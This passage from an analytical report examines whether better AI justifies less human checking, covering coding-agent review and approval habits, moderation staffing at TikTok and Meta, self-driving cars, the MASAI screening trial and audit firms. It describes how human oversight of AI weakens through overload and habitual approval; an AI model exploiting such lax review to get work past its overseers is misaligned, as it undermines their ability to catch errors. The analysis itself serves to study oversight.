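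Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, during about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the same data, describes the change less favorably, saying that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

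The interruption figures can't settle this. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but Anthropic's interruption rate doesn't include refusals, so total interventions could have fallen even though interruptions rose. Also, only 32% of interruptions were to correct Claude or supply missing technical information, and another 17% happened because it was slow or doing too much. *SWE-chat* (2026), a separate study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they split the coding with it.

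Anthropic also reports the closest thing to a measure of model quality in any of these studies. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. That would be consistent with substitution, but the size of the effect depends on the starting success rate, which Anthropic doesn't give. If success rose from 20% to 40%, failures fell by a quarter, and the elasticity of interventions with respect to failures would be about 1.7. If success rose from 40% to 80%, failures fell by two-thirds, and the elasticity would be about 0.45. Interventions would also fall if staff watched just as closely but had less to correct.

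Some users spend little time on one check because they plan to do another later. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who work with coding agents about how they review an agent's plan before it writes any code. Six skimmed the plan, limited their time on it or let it through. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another, whose approvals could look the same in a log, said that repeated requests for confirmation had taught them to press "yes, yes, yes".

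### What reviewers report about their own standards

Reviewers generally say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, asking them the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% said they initially trust AI-written changes less, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them. When some doubt remains, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

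*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that reviewers don't reject AI-written changes outright. They are more willing to spend time on a change if it is limited in scope, comes with evidence that it works and has a person who will take responsibility for it. The paper also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

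An organization can hold each change to a strict standard and still do less review overall. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes received slightly more comments than others, but a growing number of changes got no human review. The survey answers are harder to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that reviewers came to approve agents' changes more readily than people's. One possible reason is that people who are asked what they do may describe the care they think they should take. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labeling a revision as AI-written had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

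### Trust, overload or habit

Overload is the best-supported explanation. At the company with the output target, reviewers' workload doubled, but the number of changes they commented on stayed the same, and the extra changes were either approved without comment or got no human review. The drop in comments per line in AI projects also fits overload. The explanation is less convincing for the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied, because those whose waiting times rose most weren't clearly the ones whose approval rates rose most.

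The evidence for habit comes mainly from Yu and colleagues and a few interviews. It is consistent with the effort theory described earlier, in which reviewers look less closely when they rarely find anything. Justified trust is an equally plausible explanation, because agents improved quickly during these studies. Reviewers can also have good reason to trust a model and still trust it too much.

Review records can't separate these explanations because a better model and a less careful reviewer both reduce the number of errors found. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 changes, of which 2% contain an error, and catch 60% of the errors. The table shows what happens if either the error rate or the detection rate halves.

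| Situation | Errors caught in review | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 80 |
| Better model, same attention | 60 | 40 |
| Same model, half the detection rate | 60 | 140 |

The difference shows up only in the errors that escape review. Adding these to the errors caught in review also gives the model's error rate, so a company that traced later bugs back to the changes that caused them could estimate both p and d. It would have to wait long enough for bugs to appear, and some never would.

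None of these studies has such a record, and none measures the error rate of the model that wrote the code under review. *SWE-chat* does measure defects, and found that changes users left entirely to the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written only by people, and 3.2 times the rate of code that people and agents wrote together. This is a reason to doubt that less involvement is always justified, but users may leave different kinds of projects to the agent than the ones they work on themselves, and the comparison doesn't show whether a better model would narrow the gap.

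Planting test errors for reviewers to catch would give a faster answer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this for checking whether people really review an AI agent's actions before approving them. For the same purpose, it recommends recording how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of the reviews in a sample.

A software company could add changes containing deliberate errors to its reviewers' queues, label each with the model that supposedly wrote it, and vary how many changes each reviewer gets. If reviewers missed more of these errors only when their queues were long, the problem would be overload. If they missed more as they gained experience, even with short queues and the same model, the problem would be habit. If they trusted models for good reason, they would check changes labeled as coming from a weaker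 model more carefully and catch more of the errors in them.

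## What staffing records show in moderation, driving, screening and auditing

Records from content moderation, self-driving cars, breast screening and auditing give at least a rough idea of both staffing and harm, while code review records don't show how many errors get past review or what harm they do. Only breast screening has a large randomized trial in which AI replaced some of the human checking.

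### Content moderation

TikTok has cut its EU moderators by about two-fifths since early 2024, although its audience has grown. TikTok counted 6,125 moderators in its first report under the Digital Services Act (TikTok, 2023). *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reports 6,354 for the first half of 2024. The later figures in the table come from *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (The Star, 2025) and from reports by the trade news site Social Media Today on the first halves of 2025 and 2026 (Social Media Today, 2025, 2026).

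| Period | EU moderators | EU users | Moderators per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6,125 | about 136 million | 45 |
| Second half of 2024 | 5,807 | 159 million | 37 |
| First half of 2025 | about 4,530 | 169 million | 27 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 | 180 million | 20 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 | 189 million | 20 |

TikTok (2024) said in October that automation removed 80% of violating videos, up from 62% a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, automation made 94.1% of TikTok's roughly 104 million removals without human review. That leaves about 6 million removals involving a person, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators also handle appeals, user reports and popular videos that may break no rules, so these figures don't measure how long they spend on each case.

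It is much harder to tell how much TikTok's systems improved. TikTok put the error rate of its automated moderation at about 6% in September 2023 and at 1.4% in the following quarter. But the first figure seems to be the share of appealed removals that TikTok reversed, while the second is the share of all enforcement decisions that it overturned. If users appealed 23% of removals, the same system could have produced both numbers.

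The error rate then appeared to rise tenfold. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a company news post, gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. For the second half, when the EU's standard templates took effect, Trujillo and colleagues list 91.8% accuracy, 97.6% precision (the share of flagged posts that really broke the rules) and 93.8% recall. If all three figures describe the same set of posts, about 96% of them broke the rules. In that case, TikTok can't have measured this accuracy on ordinary uploads, and accuracy probably fell from 99.2% because the way it was measured changed.

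The best comparison is between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, when TikTok appears to have used the same measure. Its error rate fell by 9%, from 0.88% to 0.8%, while moderators per million users fell by 27%. If staffing per user stands in for review hours per case, the elasticity is above 3. The improvement in accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole cut. TikTok may have been saving money, or its systems may have become able to handle more kinds of content without becoming much more accurate on the kinds they already handled.

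It is also hard to judge harm from TikTok's figures. Social Media Today reports that software's share of detected violations of TikTok's mental and behavioral health rules rose from 49% in 2023 to 90% in 2025, and takes this as a sign of improvement. But this share can also rise because moderators find less. Suppose software finds 49 violating posts and moderators find another 51. If moderators later find only five, software's share rises to 91%, even though it still finds only 49 and 46 more posts stay up. TikTok did remove about 15% more content than in its previous report, which suggests that the share didn't rise only because moderators found less.

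#### Meta's increase and later cut

Meta's reports show the opposite pattern at first. Its automation overturn rate is the share of automated enforcement actions that it later reverses. Meta (2024) reported 7.47% for April to September 2024, and Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives 4.1% for the first half of 2025. Both figures combine Facebook and Instagram.

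| Reviewers | April–September 2024 | January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Portuguese | 3,447 | 5,199 |
| Other official EU languages | 2,101 | 2,733 |
| Content that needs no language skills, worldwide | about 5,400 | about 4,600 |

The number of reviewers for EU languages rose 43%, while Facebook's EU audience barely changed. Nearly three-quarters of the increase was in Spanish and Portuguese, whose review teams also cover other parts of the world, but the number for the other EU languages still rose 30%. If the overturn rate were a good measure of p, Meta would seem to have paid for more checking as its model improved.

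The strongest rival explanation is that Meta used automation more cautiously. In January 2025 it announced steps to allow more speech, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) links the company's continuing reduction in mistakes to "more targeted deployment of automated systems". Software that acts only on clear violations will have fewer decisions reversed, even if it is no better at judging any particular post. It may also leave more of the difficult posts to people, so more cautious automation could lower the overturn rate while raising the need for reviewers.

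The overturn rate also depends on which users appeal and how carefully Meta considers their appeals. For posts and other unpaid content on Facebook in early 2025, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Italian's rate was 23.1%, yet the number of Italian reviewers had fallen from 362 to 343. A firm that assigned people wherever automation made the most mistakes would probably have added Italian reviewers, unless Italian users were more likely to appeal.

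Social Media Today (2026) reports that Meta's EU moderation staff then fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its report on the first half of the year, a cut of 23%. Outsource Accelerator's *Covalen layoffs hit hundreds as Meta shifts to AI moderation* says one of Meta's contractors planned to cut as many as 720 jobs in Dublin, its second major round of cuts in six months. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had already replaced half of Meta's human review requests. Meta wanted AI to handle 90% of tasks for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

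Meta said in March 2026 that it would deploy the new systems only if they performed better, but The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) reports that Meta had already found that they did. Either way, Meta tested the systems before expanding them, although the results it announced cover only some kinds of violation.

Harm changed little in most categories. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook, and by a similar amount on Instagram. Meta plausibly attributes the rise to real-world events, but its worldwide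 figures can't separate the effect of those events from that of having fewer moderators.

Meta also harms people when it removes posts that broke no rules. By mid-2026, about 9% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also reports that false positives more than doubled in late 2025, shortly before the staff cuts. A firm that was waiting for steadily better performance would have had reason to investigate that increase before cutting back.

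In May 2024, the European Commission asked X, formerly Twitter, for information after its moderation team had shrunk by almost 20% in about six months and its coverage of EU languages had fallen from 11 to seven. Trujillo and colleagues list an accuracy of 98.8% and a recall of 98.7% for X's automated moderation in late 2025. But X also labeled nearly all its decisions in the EU's database as made without automation, and it often made them on the day the content appeared. Because these records contradict each other, we can't tell whether the team shrank because the software improved or because X was simply cutting costs.

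### Self-driving cars

In late 2017, Uber cut the staff in each of its self-driving test cars from two people to one. About five months later, on March 18, 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator had been watching a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

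Uber said it removed the second employee from its test cars because that person mainly recorded data, which the remaining operator could do. The cars still needed frequent help. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona. The change gave the operator another task and removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone.

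The Safety Board blamed the operator's distraction for the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. A second person might not have saved Herzberg, since that person could have been looking at a screen too. When Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months later, it put two people in each car again and added automatic monitoring of the operator's attention.

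#### Remote staff at Waymo and Cruise

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers without anyone at the wheel. In February 2026, it told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They mostly answer requests that a car's software sends when it cannot determine with confidence what to do. Their role is closer to the joint work described at the start than to backup review, because they can help only if the software detects that it needs help.

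Crash data suggest that Waymo could remove its drivers without raising harm. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the result depends partly on how well the human estimates match the roads and conditions where Waymo operates, but small errors in the comparison are unlikely to explain differences this large.

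The data can't show whether 70 assistants are enough. The right number depends on the worst hour as well as the average error rate, because a small team can serve a large fleet only when cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that its remote staff fell behind and some cars stopped in the street. If 1,000 cars asked 70 assistants for help at once and each answer took a minute, the last car would wait about 14 minutes.

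Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, used far more people than Waymo. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 workers per car, who intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise's staffing figure covers more jobs than Waymo's, so the two aren't a fair comparison of remote assistance. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise returned to the road in 2024 with people behind the wheel, before General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis later that year.

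#### Tesla's in-car monitors

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to watch for trouble. In January 2026, it began offering some rides without an employee in the car, though staff elsewhere may still have followed those cars.

Crash rates from monitored rides don't show whether it was safe to remove the monitor. In the notation used here, they measure p × (1 − d), the errors that remain after the monitor intervenes, rather than p. If the software makes 10 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and the monitor prevents nine, the record shows one crash, but there would have been ten without the monitor. To answer the safety question, Tesla would need to publish how often monitors intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't. In its early crash reports to the federal regulator, Tesla withheld the descriptions of what happened.

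### Breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial is the clearest test of whether AI can replace human checking without making people less safe. In European screening programs, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either this procedure or AI-supported screening.

In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for riskier examinations, marks on suspicious areas. The AI replaced most of the second readings, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

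Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the reading workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening. These are the trial's best measure of harm because they include cancers that the radiologists missed, as well as new, fast-growing ones.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
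|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, from about 2.1 per woman to 1.2. Interval cancers fell by 12%, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women. Chance could account for that difference, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. But the researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would count as no worse, and the whole range is below that limit. False alarms were about as common in both groups.

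Random assignment rules out most of the rival explanations that complicate the evidence from the other industries, because changes in the patients, the budget or the law would have affected both groups. But it doesn't separate the effect of the AI's risk scores, used to decide which examinations needed a second reader, from the effect of its marks, which helped radiologists find cancers. A hospital that used the scores to cut readings but didn't show radiologists the marks might get worse results.

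The extra detections are also harder to interpret than the reduction in work. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, many of the additional ones would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused illness, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Longer follow-up can help distinguish the two.

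The trial also counted readings rather than hours, so the saving in radiologists' time would be less than 44% if the remaining examinations took longer to read. All the women attended screening in one country, with one AI system and experienced readers. In the experiments described earlier, less experienced radiologists were more easily misled by wrong suggestions, so another hospital would need to monitor its own interval cancers before assuming the same result.

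### Auditing

When a company corrects accounts it has already published, this restatement can reveal that its auditor missed an error. Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and Fedyk (2022) used restatements in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, a study of the 36 largest US audit firms. They measured each firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees who worked on AI, whom they identified from the résumés of more than 310,000 employees.

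This method tracks AI staff and accountants in the same records and doesn't require asking firms what they spend. But a larger AI team doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate model, because a firm could hire good engineers and still get poor software, or buy excellent software without hiring anyone.

Fedyk and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment over the previous three years was associated with a 5% reduction in the likelihood of a restatement. Audit fees fell by about 0.9%. The number of accounting employees fell by 3.6% after three years and 7.1% after four, mostly at junior levels. A study that ended two years after the investment could have missed most of these job losses.

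The number of accountants fell while one measure of quality improved, which is consistent with AI replacing some human checking. But the result covers accountants in general, not only those who checked the work of software, and it doesn't include hours per audit. A firm that took on fewer clients could employ fewer accountants and still spend as long on each audit.

The main alternative explanation for fewer restatements is better management. A firm that invests early in AI may also train its staff well, choose less risky clients or reorganize its offices, any of which could reduce restatements. Fedyk and colleagues compared firms over time, which controls for permanent differences between them but not for other improvements firms made while adopting AI. Restatements are also an incomplete measure of harm, because they occur only when someone discovers the error.

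In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, reviewed how six of the country's largest audit firms approve automated tools. It found that the firms generally tracked how often staff used the tools but didn't monitor how the tools affected audit quality. A firm that later cut junior staff based on those usage figures wouldn't know whether its auditors missed fewer errors when they used the tools.

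### Which came first, the evidence or the cut

| Case | Evidence of performance before the cut | What happened to human checking afterward |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | A small fall in the reported error rate | A rise of 64 moderators in 2026, after much larger cuts |
| Meta | Company tests on some kinds of violation | Further cuts planned |
| Uber | Frequent interventions still needed | Second operator restored after a death |
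| Waymo | Years of testing with people in the cars | Remote assistance only |
| Breast screening | Smaller studies, then a randomized trial with one reader kept | Two readers kept for the riskiest examinations |
| Audit firms | Fewer restatements, but little monitoring of individual tools | Fewer junior accountants over several years |

The MASAI researchers could find screening errors more easily than moderation companies can find their own errors, because a missed cancer usually becomes known within a few years through records that the screening clinic doesn't control. A harmful post that nobody reports may never be counted, and the platform that saves money by employing fewer moderators also produces most of the statistics. Outsiders can partly check Waymo's safety record, since police reports and injured people make its serious crashes hard to hide, but only the company can see most of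 its remote staff's work.

Uber and Cruise, the clearest cases of firms restoring human checking, each did so after a single, highly visible crash. The harm from weaker moderation is usually spread over many people, with no single event that would force a company to rehire. TikTok added 64 moderators in early 2026, an increase of less than 2%, while its audience grew by 5%.
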